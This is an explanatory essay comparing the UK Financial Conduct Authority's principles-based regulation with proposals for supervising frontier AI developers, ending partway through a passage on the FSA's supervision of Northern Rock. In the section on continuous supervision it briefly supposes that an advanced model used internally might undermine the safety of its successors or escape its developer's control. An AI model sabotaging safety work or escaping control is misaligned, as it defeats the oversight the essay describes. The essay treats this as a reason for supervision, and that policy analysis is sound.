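# The UK Financial Conduct Authority as a model for regulating frontier AI developers

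## How the Financial Conduct Authority regulates by principles

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom, including banks, insurers, lenders, investment managers, payment companies and many smaller businesses. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it must protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. It must also support economic growth where those aims allow. The FCA took over in 2013 from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had been the country's single financial regulator since 2001. A separate body, the Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

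The FCA describes its approach as "principles-based and focused on outcomes". It holds firms to a short list of general duties, leaves them to work out what those duties require of their business, and then judges whether they got it right. Several researchers have proposed that governments oversee developers of the most capable AI systems in much the same way. Whether they should depends a good deal on how the FCA's approach works in practice, which is more complicated than the short list suggests.

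### Principles and rules

A rule is a requirement specific enough that a firm can tell in advance whether it complies. Principles-based regulation relies instead on general duties that the firm must work out how to apply, and the regulator then judges how it applied them. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers can check their speedometers and a police officer with a speed gun will reach the same answer. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Drivers must take account of the rain, the children on the pavement and the state of their brakes, and may learn only afterwards that a court disagrees with them.

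In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2008) compares three ways a regulator could try to make stockbrokers deal promptly for their customers. It could require them to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. This rule is clear, but some customers would do better from a slower sale, and a broker can escape it by bundling small orders into a large one. The regulator could instead require brokers to treat customers fairly. This is hard to dodge and covers unforeseen situations, but broker and regulator may disagree about what is fair. Or the regulator could write a long rule full of definitions and exceptions. It would fit more cases than the short one, but each added condition creates a new gap, and Black argues that past a certain point more precision brings less certainty. On this account, a firm knows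 what a rule requires when it interprets the rule the same way as the regulator and any tribunal above them, whether the rule is general or precise.

Black advises putting principles at the top and adding detailed rules beneath them where they help. Most regimes are structured this way. British drivers, for example, must obey the posted speed limit, but they can commit the offence of careless driving well below it.

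### The Principles for Businesses

The FCA sets out twelve general duties for firms, called the Principles for Businesses, in *PRIN 2.1 The Principles*, a section of its rulebook. The first is "A firm must conduct its business with integrity." The rest deal with skill, care and diligence; management and risk control; financial resources; market conduct; customers' interests; communications with clients; conflicts of interest; the suitability of advice; the protection of clients' assets; relations with regulators; and outcomes for retail customers. Principle 6 requires a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". Principle 11 requires it to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to tell the FCA about anything the FCA would reasonably expect to hear of, so a firm must report a serious problem even if nobody has asked about it. Principle 12 is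 the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023.

The first version of the list, ten principles from 1992, came out of a power struggle between an earlier regulator, the Securities and Investments Board, and the industry's self-regulatory bodies. The Board could not force these bodies to amend their rulebooks. According to Black, it introduced principles that applied to every firm mainly to establish that it was in charge.

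The Principles are legally binding. Under the FCA's *PRIN Principles for Businesses* (2025), a breach alone exposes a firm to disciplinary sanctions, including fines. The FCA must show that the firm was at fault, and what counts as fault varies between Principles. A firm breaches Principle 3, on management and control, if it fails to take reasonable care in organising itself, but not merely because it failed to control an unforeseeable risk. The FCA can also rely on the Principles when it demands information, changes a firm's permission to do business, or seeks a court order. A private person cannot sue for damages over a breach of a Principle, although Black notes that customers can sue over some similarly general provisions that have the status of rules, such as the one on suitable advice.

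The FSA used this legal force in a case against Citigroup. Five traders in the bank's London office built a program that placed sell orders for European government bonds on many markets at once. They sold €12.9bn of bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8bn at lower prices. At least one market closed, others were in disorder for days, and several governments were furious. No rule forbade the trades, because no rule-writer had imagined them. In June 2005 the FSA took back £9.96m in profits and fined Citigroup £4m, less than half that amount. It based the case on breaches of Principles 2 and 3 alone, though it had earlier said that it would not bring cases on Principles by themselves. In Black's view, the episode shows that a chief advantage of principles is to protect a regulator from its own lack of foresight.

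The FCA also has detailed rules beneath its dozen Principles. Its Handbook runs to around 10,000 pages, according to City AM's *FCA to rip 140 pages out of handbook in deregulation drive*, and the cut in that headline is about one page in seventy. Each paragraph is marked R for a binding rule or G for guidance. Principle 12 is a single sentence, but the FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty* adds eleven sections of rules and guidance to it, down to how a firm must define the target market for a product. The FCA acknowledges that the length and complexity of its requirements have long worried firms, but detailed rules also reassure compliance departments. When the FCA asked in 2024 how to simplify its requirements, most of the 172 respondents did not want a wholesale review.

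The FCA warns firms that its other rules and guidance do not exhaust the Principles, which also cover new or unforeseen situations. A firm can therefore follow every specific rule that applies to it and still breach a Principle.

### One firm's path through the system

A small company that wants to manage people's savings cannot lawfully start without authorisation, the permission a firm needs before it carries on a regulated financial activity. The company is applying to come inside the perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that the regulator oversees and those it does not. It must meet a set of minimum standards, one of which is that it be "fit and proper". The FCA treats readiness to abide by the Principles as a critical factor in deciding whether to authorise a firm, so the Principles matter before the company has any customers.

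Once authorised, the firm comes under supervision, which is continuing oversight by officials who can obtain non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. The FCA oversees firms more closely if they could do more damage. It assigns dedicated teams to the firms with the greatest potential impact on consumers and markets, and supervises most others in portfolios of firms with similar business models. The savings company would go into a portfolio.

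Suppose FCA supervisors come to doubt a firm's defences against money laundering, perhaps because of a whistleblower. They can demand information or ask for an attestation, a formal assurance from the firm that it has dealt with a particular problem. If they want an expert's view, they can require a review by an outside "skilled person" under section 166 of the 2000 Act. The FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays. The FCA used this power 31 times in 2025/26, and the 19 reviews that finished that year cost £2.5m on average, which is a large sum for a small firm. In 26 of the 31 cases the firm appointed the reviewer. The Act requires the FCA to approve the choice, but a reviewer whom the firm selects and pays is not fully independent.

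If the review goes badly, the next step is a restriction on the firm's business. In one case from 2025/26, a skilled person found weak checks on customers and transactions, and the firm agreed to take on no new clients while it fixed them. The FCA generally seeks such agreement. Firms accepted 321 voluntary requirements that year, while the FCA used its intervention powers without consent only 13 times. A firm that refuses knows the FCA may act anyway, as it did when it stopped the payment services of BeAccount, an electronic money company, and ordered it to return customers' funds. A firm in that position can put its case to the FCA's decision-maker and can refer the decision to the independent Upper Tribunal. No firm referred an intervention to the tribunal in 2025/26.

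While restrictions address harm that may still happen, enforcement is formal investigation and sanction after a suspected breach. The FCA appoints investigators, and a case that is neither closed nor settled goes to its Regulatory Decisions Committee or to litigation. A firm that contests the outcome can again go to the Upper Tribunal. The FCA can fine, censure, ban individuals from the industry and prosecute certain crimes. It can also pursue named executives under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes them personally answerable for defined parts of a firm.

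The FCA imposed £129m in fines in 2025/26, £122m of it on seven firms. Over three-quarters of its enforcement work concerns financial crime, and only 24 of the 127 operations open at the end of March 2026 were classed as helping consumers. Enforcement can be very slow. Of the 36 operations the FCA closed during the year, 15 had lasted five years or more, and 16 ended with no further action. The FCA says it is getting faster, and points to ten operations since July 2024 that reached a public result within 16 months.

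Fines do not compensate customers, so redress, the money paid to make good a loss after misconduct, often comes by another route. Customers can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a separate body that decides individual disputes. The ombudsman bases its decision on what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and can take the Principles into account, so a firm may have to compensate a customer for breaching a duty that the customer could not sue over. The FCA can also require or negotiate repayment, and it counted £82.1m in payments to consumers and investors in 2025/26.

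The FCA regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026). Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510* reports that the group had 5,510 staff at the end of March 2026, including 1,811 in supervision, policy and competition, 774 in enforcement and market oversight, and 702 in authorisations. Even if all 1,811 were supervisors, each would have about twenty firms to watch. The FCA's budget for 2025/26 was £783.5m, according to Insurance Age's *FCA confirms £38.8m broker fees for 2025/26*.

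The firms that the FCA regulates pay for its work. It collected £761m in fees and levies from them in 2025/26, and used £71.2m of the penalties it had kept to lower the bills of firms that had complied. Penalties beyond the amount it may keep go to the Treasury. The FCA answers to the Treasury and to Parliament, but does not depend on either for its annual budget.

### What principles need in order to work

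A regulator can have principles in its rulebook without regulating by them. Black's example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. The relevant British and American accounting provisions were almost identical, but the two countries applied them differently. British Columbia's securities regulator, by contrast, never got its new principles into force but changed how it supervised anyway. What Black calls "full" principles-based regulation requires both written principles and a continuing conversation between regulator and firm about what those principles mean, with negotiation before punishment and close attention to the firm's internal controls. Black's main example was the FSA, which committed itself in 2007 to a "more principles-based" approach.

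Full principles-based regulation demands a lot of everyone involved. The regulator has to be clear about its aims and predictable in its enforcement, and firms have to want to do more than the minimum. The two sides have to deal closely with each other and trust each other, and people must not rush to court at every disagreement (a condition Black thought most relevant to the United States). Black argues that even when these conditions hold, principles tend to undermine their own advantages, and describes seven such paradoxes.

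Two of the paradoxes concern meaning. The interpretive paradox is that a duty can be written in general terms but be quite specific in practice. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, did not specify what proportion of a company's shares had to be available to the public, but people who worked in that market knew that the exchange wanted at least 10 per cent, which an outsider could not have learned from the rulebook. The communicative paradox is that plain language helps managers see the purpose of a duty, but a regulator that keeps explaining itself can obscure that purpose again. During its Treating Customers Fairly campaign on Principle 6, the FSA issued so many speeches and papers that compliance officers and lawyers searched each one for hints of a change.

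Three more paradoxes arise inside the firm. One is the compliance paradox, in which principles leave firms free to choose how to comply, but firms may respond by playing safe and copying one another. Black takes it from Schwarcz (2008), who argued in *The 'Principles' Paradox* that people facing unpredictable liability will pick the most conservative reading of a principle, and so behave as if they were subject to a rule, unless the regime protects judgements made in good faith. Under Treating Customers Fairly, consultants sold broadly similar systems to one firm after another. The evidence for this was anecdotal, and Black acknowledged that nobody had yet researched it in detail.

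The evidence for the internal management paradox is slightly firmer. Principles leave difficult judgements to a firm's compliance staff, which strengthens a good department but overwhelms a weak one. In a PwC survey that Black cites, 30 per cent of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete understanding or acceptance of compliance was a significant hurdle. The ethical paradox is that a principle should make a firm ask whether its conduct is right, but because the firm cannot be sure what the regulator will accept, it comes to treat compliance as one more risk to manage and breach as an option that carries a penalty. Consulting firms were telling their clients to weigh the cost of complying against the risk of not complying.

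The supervisory and enforcement paradox concerns how hard a regulator should punish breaches of its principles. If it never enforces them, they lose credibility, but if it penalises every slip, firms will demand detailed rules until little of the principles is left. Political backing matters a great deal to enforcement. In the British pensions scandal of the 1990s, firms had been selling people unsuitable personal pensions for years without the regulator acting. When the Securities and Investments Board finally used broad duties about suitable advice to make firms review those sales, critics accused it of applying new standards to old conduct. The Board had the will and enough political support to carry on, but a more timid regulator, or one with less support from ministers, might have dropped the matter.

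Black's last paradox, and the one given most weight, is that principles can help to build trust between regulator and firm, but do not work unless some trust already exists. For example, the FSA offered to confirm guidance that trade bodies had written. It said that firms could rely on this guidance as protection against enforcement, and that it would not treat departures from the guidance as breaches in themselves. The offer was not a formal legal safe harbour, so its value depended on how far firms trusted the FSA to keep to it.

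Switching to detailed rules would not remove most of these difficulties. Firms find ways around precise rules too, and a longer rulebook will not make a reluctant regulator more willing to enforce it. So when supervision fails under a principles-based regime, the principles are not necessarily the cause.

### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Governments have begun to regulate them. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Lawmakers have to decide how specific such requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the alternatives: a law could say that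 frontier systems should be safe and secure, or it could make developers test for dangerous capabilities by a fixed protocol. With a fixed protocol, developers would know what they had to do and a regulator could check compliance cheaply, but the protocol could soon be out of date and might encourage box-ticking. A general duty would adapt as the technology changed, but it would cost more to enforce and would need a regulator able to judge whether a company had met it.

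## The argument for supervising frontier AI developers by principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with general duties for frontier AI developers, even though these cost more to enforce than detailed rules. They think nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and regulators can learn to judge a developer's safety work sooner than they can learn to prescribe it. Other writers have since worked out what kind of oversight such duties would need and which companies it should cover.

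### How specific each requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum. They place each requirement on it separately, because a single law could require exact information about every new model and still leave testing methods open. They also distinguish three levels, each adding detail to the one above: legislation passed by a parliament, regulation issued by an agency, and voluntary standards written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In a rules-based regime, the agency's regulations are already fairly specific, whereas in a principles-based regime both legislation and regulations stay general, and even the voluntary standards may be only a little more precise.

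How specific a requirement can safely be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, and how much legal certainty matters. Companies can have latitude if they want roughly what the regulator wants, but otherwise they need either a specific rule or close supervision. Who should write the detail depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests match the public's, and whether a higher body can oversee a lower one.

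Schuett and colleagues put these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government had listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. They would write the duty to have a safety framework mostly as a principle rather than as detailed rules. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It typically includes a promise to pause if the developer cannot put the necessary safeguards in place. In 2024, experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which capabilities, and companies held much of the relevant information. The law should therefore require a framework and describe its purpose and main components, rather than set the danger thresholds itself, and leave regulators to examine what each developer produces.

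Testing for dangerous capabilities should also be governed mostly by principles, partly because a simple test can miss what a model is able to do. To bring out its abilities, testers have to give it tools, reword their requests or train it further. The best method can differ between models, and a developer's own staff usually know the most about theirs. If a statute fixed the testing protocol, developers could follow it and still underestimate what their models can do.

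Schuett and colleagues do, however, favour quite specific requirements for reporting to government, because officials already know roughly what information they want and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They put security somewhere between principles and specific rules. Attacks unique to AI systems are still poorly understood, but national security agencies know a great deal about protecting secrets from hostile states, and experts have drafted fairly prescriptive guidance on protecting AI models from theft.

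Overall, they recommend that governments initially require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and that regulators and independent third parties watch closely how developers do this. They also recommend that governments urgently build up their regulators' capacity.

The proposed oversight is quite intrusive. Before releasing a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside organisations would test models and check whether developers had followed their own frameworks. A regulator could rely on external experts at first, but should eventually be able to judge a safety case itself.

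Schuett and colleagues expect the regime to become more rules-based as good practices emerge and regulators gain experience. Regulation can also move the other way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began with detailed requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements proved burdensome and unable to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. However, nuclear regulators started out with more expertise than the industry because the American military had developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators start with less expertise than AI developers.

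If "best practice" means whatever developers have been doing, the rules that eventually replace the principles may write the developers' choices into law. Regulators would need enough independent knowledge by then to judge whether a common practice is also a good one.

### The seven assumptions

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if one or more of them is wrong. In plain words, they are:

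- A. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
- B. Many safety practices are still new, so it is often unclear what a developer should do to reduce a risk.
- C. Developers are better placed than anyone else to invent safety practices.
- D. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and competition will tend to make them spend too little on safety.
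- E. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- F. Regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.
- G. Frontier AI developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Assumptions A and B are reasons not to write detailed rules too early. C is a reason to let developers design their own safeguards. They employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay well and can give staff unrestricted access to models. A rule that prescribed today's methods would give them little reason to look for better ones. But they might not look for better ones under a principle either, if they reacted to an uncertain duty as Black feared financial firms would, by playing safe and copying one another.

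Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether D supports regulation by principles or by rules. A company with the wrong incentives may read a general duty in its own favour, but it may also game a precise rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. D does support close oversight under either approach.

The argument depends most on F, which is in tension with E, because regulators who know so little may not be good judges. Schuett and colleagues answer that checking a safety practice is significantly easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. This is plausible when the weakness is visible in the document, since an examiner can find a gap in a safety case without being able to write a better one. It is less plausible when the developer has failed to test for something, because the examiner has to know what is missing. If F is false,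 the regulator may approve whichever company writes the most persuasive report.

The argument for supervising by principles relies on there being only a handful of frontier developers, with millions of customers, valuations in the billions and enough money for good lawyers. A small start-up might not be able to afford such lawyers, which is one reason not to apply the regime to ordinary AI companies.

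### What rules and principles cost

The number of companies also matters because it affects how often a rule would be used. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that a rule is the better choice if people will use it often. Lawmakers must do more work to write a rule, because they have to decide its content before anyone acts on it, but they only do this once. A principle, which Kaplow calls a "standard", takes less work to write, but firms and officials must then work out what it means in each new case.

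A simplified version needs three numbers. Suppose that a rule costs F to write and r each time someone applies it, while a principle costs nothing to write and s each time. Both r and s can include the firm's legal advice as well as the regulator's time. After n applications, the rule has cost F + rn and the principle has cost sn. The rule is cheaper once

n > F / (s − r).

In a hypothetical example, writing a good rule costs £5m, checking one firm against it costs £2,000, and judging one firm against a principle costs £12,000. Each application of the rule saves £10,000, so the rule pays for itself after 500 applications. The table compares a financial regulator that applies the requirement once to each of 35,000 firms with an AI regulator that applies it once to each of ten developers.

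| Illustrative case | Applications | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a principle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial firms | 35,000 | £75m | £420m |
| Frontier AI developers | 10 | £5.02m | £0.12m |

The rule saves £345m for the financial firms but wastes £4.9m for the AI developers, because so few developers use it. The FCA's arrangements fit this pattern reasonably well. It has thousands of pages of detail for its 35,500 firms and reserves dedicated teams for the firms that could do the most damage. Frontier AI developers are much closer in number to that second group.

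But the result depends on the figures. Judging an AI developer's safety case would surely cost more than £12,000. Suppose it costs £500,000, checking a developer against a rule costs £50,000, and writing the rule still costs £5m. The break-even point then falls from 500 applications to about eleven. At ten assessments a year, the first year costs £5m under the principle and £5.5m under the rule. By the end of the second year, the totals are £10m under the principle and £6m under the rule.

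The rule is cheaper only if it is still usable in the second year. If lawmakers have to rewrite it every year, they pay the £5m again each time, and the principle stays slightly cheaper. The case for principles therefore needs assumptions A and B as well as a small number of developers. A and B imply that a rule for frontier AI would be hard to write and would soon go out of date. By contrast, a rule on keeping clients' money separate from a firm's own can serve thousands of financial firms for years. As AI safety practices settle, rules for them should become cheaper to write and last longer, which fits the shift towards rules that Schuett and colleagues expect.

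The arithmetic leaves out the cost of a wrong decision, which may be far larger than the cost of making the decision. Suppose one approach adds one in a thousand to the yearly chance that a regulator lets through a system that does £100bn of damage. The added expected cost is £100m a year, or twenty times the cost of writing the rule. This does not show which approach to prefer, because a fixed protocol might miss a new danger, while a developer might persuade an examiner using judgement to dismiss a known one.

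The formula also takes the regulator's skill for granted. An incompetent regulator can apply a principle very cheaply by believing whatever the company tells it, and this would look like a saving in the formula. Applying principles competently requires hiring and training experts before the first decision, and with ten developers there are few cases over which to spread that cost. Writing good rules would take much of the same expertise, so this does not clearly favour rules, but principles for AI would save less than the first calculation suggests.

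### What supervisors would do

The proposal for AI combines principles with supervision, though a government could use either alone. A court could apply a general duty without any supervisor, but it might do so years after the harm, and waiting that long could be disastrous. Supervisors could check compliance with exact requirements, as bank examiners do in much of their work, but officials do not yet know what exact requirements to set for AI developers.

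In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Authorisation works similarly in British finance. Developers would regularly report their activities, safety measures and test results to supervisors, who could also request more information, read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and sit in on meetings.

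At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. Wills thinks this approach suits a technology whose worst dangers are still speculative, because the government can learn about it and prepare to act without imposing rigid rules now. Supervisors could also see systems that a company uses internally and has not announced, which scrutiny of public products would not reveal.

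Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), would allow supervision of an industry only where three demanding conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could in fact achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI qualifies. Anyone who thinks that mandatory testing or liability for damage would achieve the objective can deny that the first condition is met, and the third depends on how effective supervisors are in practice.

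The drawbacks that Wills concedes are considerable:

- Discretion sits uneasily with the rule of law, and officials may use it arbitrarily.
- Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies know more and pay far better.
- Companies may not know what they have to do to comply.
- Zealous supervisors may block useful products.
- The remit may spread to problems that other regulators handle better.
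- Hackers may target supervisors to get at companies' secrets.

Wills believes that careful design and good hiring can contain these problems. Wills suggests that even if governments cannot match industry salaries, they can offer talented people public service and real decision-making authority. That will attract some people, but probably not everyone a regulator needs.

In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett argues for a more intensive version, "dedicated continuous supervision", in which particular officials concentrate on one company long enough to learn how it works. In 2014, for example, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Supervisors receive information continuously through frequent reports, automated monitoring, regular meetings and unscheduled checks, and they periodically examine the company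 in more depth.

AI supervisors might read logs of a model's outputs and records of its reasoning, and sometimes examine the model's internal workings at the company's premises. Most of the time they would assess how the developer manages risk. If something looked odd, they would investigate, perhaps by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result.

Bennett supports continuous oversight mainly because an inspection on release day would come too late. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, but Bennett expects the most serious dangers to arise earlier, when companies use their most advanced models internally for AI research. Such a model might undermine the safety of its successors or escape the company's control.

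This approach would be far too expensive for most industries. Bennett thinks it is feasible for frontier AI because the potential harm is so large and only three to six American companies are at the frontier. At the Federal Reserve's ratio, six developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors. The FCA has about one member of staff in supervision, policy and competition for every twenty firms. An AI regulator that copied the FCA's principles could therefore watch each company much more closely than the FCA watches most firms.

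Even so, companies could keep secrets. Supervisors cannot read everything, so they rely on the company to select and organise much of what they see, and they cannot monitor private conversations. Bennett points out that every other form of regulation has the same problem, usually in a worse form. Supervision does, however, make regulatory capture more likely, because it involves long and friendly contact between officials and companies. Bennett takes several remedies from Wills, which include moving supervisors to a new company at least every five years, examining the same question at several companies at once, and making officials wait several years before they join a company they supervised.

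The waiting period may be a particular problem in AI because there are so few frontier developers. It could shut a specialist out of most of the best-paid jobs in the field. That would protect the regulator from some conflicts of interest but make it harder to recruit the people on whom assumption F depends.

### Regulating the company

A supervisor also needs to know which developers to supervise. Wills's example of a computing threshold would bring a developer under supervision once it used enough computing power to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should base supervision on the company instead of the model.

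Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that never became law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type do better when they have more computing power and time to work on an answer, which a measure of training computation does not capture. It is also hard to decide what to count, such as whether to include a failed training run or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

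Defining the threshold for regulation by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a test based on the company's finances instead. For example, a law might cover any company that spends more than $1bn a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

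They also think that many of the dangers concern the company as a whole. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage an internal safety system. Two models could be fairly harmless on their own but dangerous together, if one were a capable agent and the other knew a lot about biological weapons. In this respect a developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A medicine does not usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

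This brings the AI proposal closer to the British model, because the FCA's Principles also bind firms and cover how they organise themselves. But Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue for principles as such, and they leave open whether covered companies should only have to disclose information or face something as strict as nuclear regulation. Their spending threshold is a rule, which is sensible because a company should be able to tell in advance whether it is covered, even if its duties are general.

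Companies might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious among so few companies. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier. That would be a problem for the whole proposal, because with hundreds of dangerous developers, principles would lose much of their cost advantage and no regulator could give each company a team of twenty.

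### Doubts about principles and supervisors

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, regards principles as a necessary starting point but a poor basis for legislation. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the second half of 2026, calls for mandatory standards that the government sets and enforces. Developers would contribute expertise but would not make the final decisions. Government bodies would verify compliance at first and could later hand some of this work to approved private assessors.

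ARI bases its case on the developers' record, arguing that over the previous two years each of the three leading developers had retreated from its own safety commitments or found a way around them, with no external standard to stop it. This is a serious problem for a regime in which developers comply by writing good safety frameworks. If a company weakened its framework, a regulator could object, but it would have to explain why a general duty of safety required the old version to a company that had written both versions and probably knew more about the subject.

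ARI also wants a rules-based approach to stopping deployment. In June 2026 the federal government in effect curbed the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. ARI would replace such interventions with a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a system, and would protect penalties from "political whims".

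That is a good argument against unbounded discretion, but supervising by principles doesn't require unbounded discretion. The FCA makes judgements under general duties, and a firm that disagrees can take the matter to an independent tribunal. ARI's procedure would also require judgement, because it would apply where a system posed "substantial risks to public safety", and somebody would have to decide what counts as substantial. The two sides could probably agree on a fixed procedure that leaves room for judgement. They differ more over who should decide what adequate safety means, and how soon the government should write it down.

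In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, raises a more basic doubt about whether supervision works even in banking. He starts from the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in spring 2023, three of the four largest bank failures in American history by assets, unadjusted for inflation. Politicians, bankers and the regulators themselves all put much of the blame on supervisors.

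It was less clear what the supervisors should have done. Congress has told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound, but has never specified how safe. Perfect safety would mean very little lending, so the target has to be lower. Tarullo argues that detailed rules on banks' capital and liquidity now imply a target, and that supervisors' job is to stop banks from undermining it, deliberately or not. A bank might obey every rule and still take on more risk than the rules were meant to allow.

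Tarullo doubts that supervisors can do this reliably. Banks need supervisors because their balance sheets are opaque, but that opacity also makes it hard for the supervisors' superiors, Congress and the public to tell whether the supervisors are doing a good job. Agencies try to keep control by standardising the work, which can discourage supervisors from using their judgement and burden banks with pointless demands. The weaknesses at the three failed banks lasted for years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties. Leaders who favour a light touch or cut supervisory resources will make failure more likely, but Tarullo expects periodic, significant failures even under leaders who believe in strong supervision.

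This evidence comes from American supervision of banks' financial soundness, which in Britain is mainly the job of the Prudential Regulation Authority. Tarullo acknowledges that three failures do not show that supervision is generally useless. The failures that supervisors prevented are also hard to count. But the argument is directly relevant to Wills's third condition, that supervision must be able to achieve its objective. It also suggests that procedures meant to restrain arbitrary officials may discourage good judgement too.

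Frontier AI has no equivalent of the capital rules that bank supervisors use to judge roughly how much risk is too much. Bennett recognises that there is no agreed measure of a model's safety and sees this as a further reason for flexible supervision. Tarullo's account of banking suggests that it would also make supervision difficult. If a law required developers to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", the supervisor would have to decide what that level was, under pressure from companies that wanted to release their products.

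## Northern Rock and HBOS: supervision before the 2008 crisis

Tarullo's evidence comes from American banks, but Britain has two well-known cases in Northern Rock and HBOS, both large mortgage lenders. Northern Rock needed emergency support from the Bank of England in September 2007, and HBOS needed it in October 2008. The FSA supervised both and had recently committed to relying more on principles. The official inquiries found many problems besides the principles, which critics have often blamed.

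### The FSA's 2007 policy

"Principles-based regulation: focusing on the outcomes that matter", published by the FSA in April 2007, set out plans to replace many detailed requirements with broad duties, judge firms by results instead of procedures, and give senior managers more responsibility for complying. One flagship change was a new rulebook on how firms treat customers, which Investment Executive reported would be about half the length of the old one. The FSA kept detailed rules where European directives required them.

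For banks, the most important part of the policy was the FSA's offer of lighter treatment to firms that it considered well run and that dealt with it openly. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *FSA to reward good "principles-based" practice* that such firms might see "relatively lower levels of regulatory capital, less frequent risk assessments" and more reliance on their own managers. The FSA called this a "regulatory dividend". Principles do not require such an offer, since a regulator could hold every bank to a general duty to manage its risks and still inspect them all closely. The offer was also flawed in practice, because the FSA could hardly know which banks deserved less scrutiny without examining them closely first.

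Ministers wanted the FSA to regulate lightly. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "Not just a light touch but a limited touch". The law required the FSA to consider the country's competitive position, and its budget was tight. Few outsiders objected. In April 2007 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that other regulators increasingly saw the FSA's approach as a model.

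*The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official inquiry report by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), describes this climate. The report considers it "inherently unlikely" that the FSA's leaders would have proposed higher capital requirements or limits on banks' growth before summer 2007. If they had, banks would probably have complained that the FSA was damaging London's competitiveness. This explanation is convenient for the FSA's successors, but Brown's speeches support it.

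### Northern Rock

Northern Rock had been a building society, a savings and mortgage institution owned by its members. Building societies traditionally lend out their savers' money, but Northern Rock's deposits came to only 31 per cent of its lending. At the end of 2006 it got 40 per cent of its funding by selling securities backed by its mortgages, 24 per cent from wholesale borrowing (loans from financial institutions and investors rather than the public) and 6 per cent from covered bonds, which are also secured on mortgages. Borrowers would take decades to repay their mortgages, but the investors the bank depended on could stop lending to it much sooner.

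Investors stopped lending to Northern Rock in summer 2007, alarmed by losses on risky American mortgages. On 14 September the bank announced that it had emergency support from the Bank of England. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew just over £4.6bn in a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The government eventually guaranteed up to £51bn of the bank's liabilities. Parliament's Treasury Committee called this the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. In its *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, the committee mainly blamed the directors and their "reckless business model", but it also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

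The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. As a "high impact" firm, Northern Rock should have had "close and continuous" supervision, with planned meetings and regular reassessment of its risks. Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game* that supervisors held eight such meetings in that period: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day, and the other two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007.

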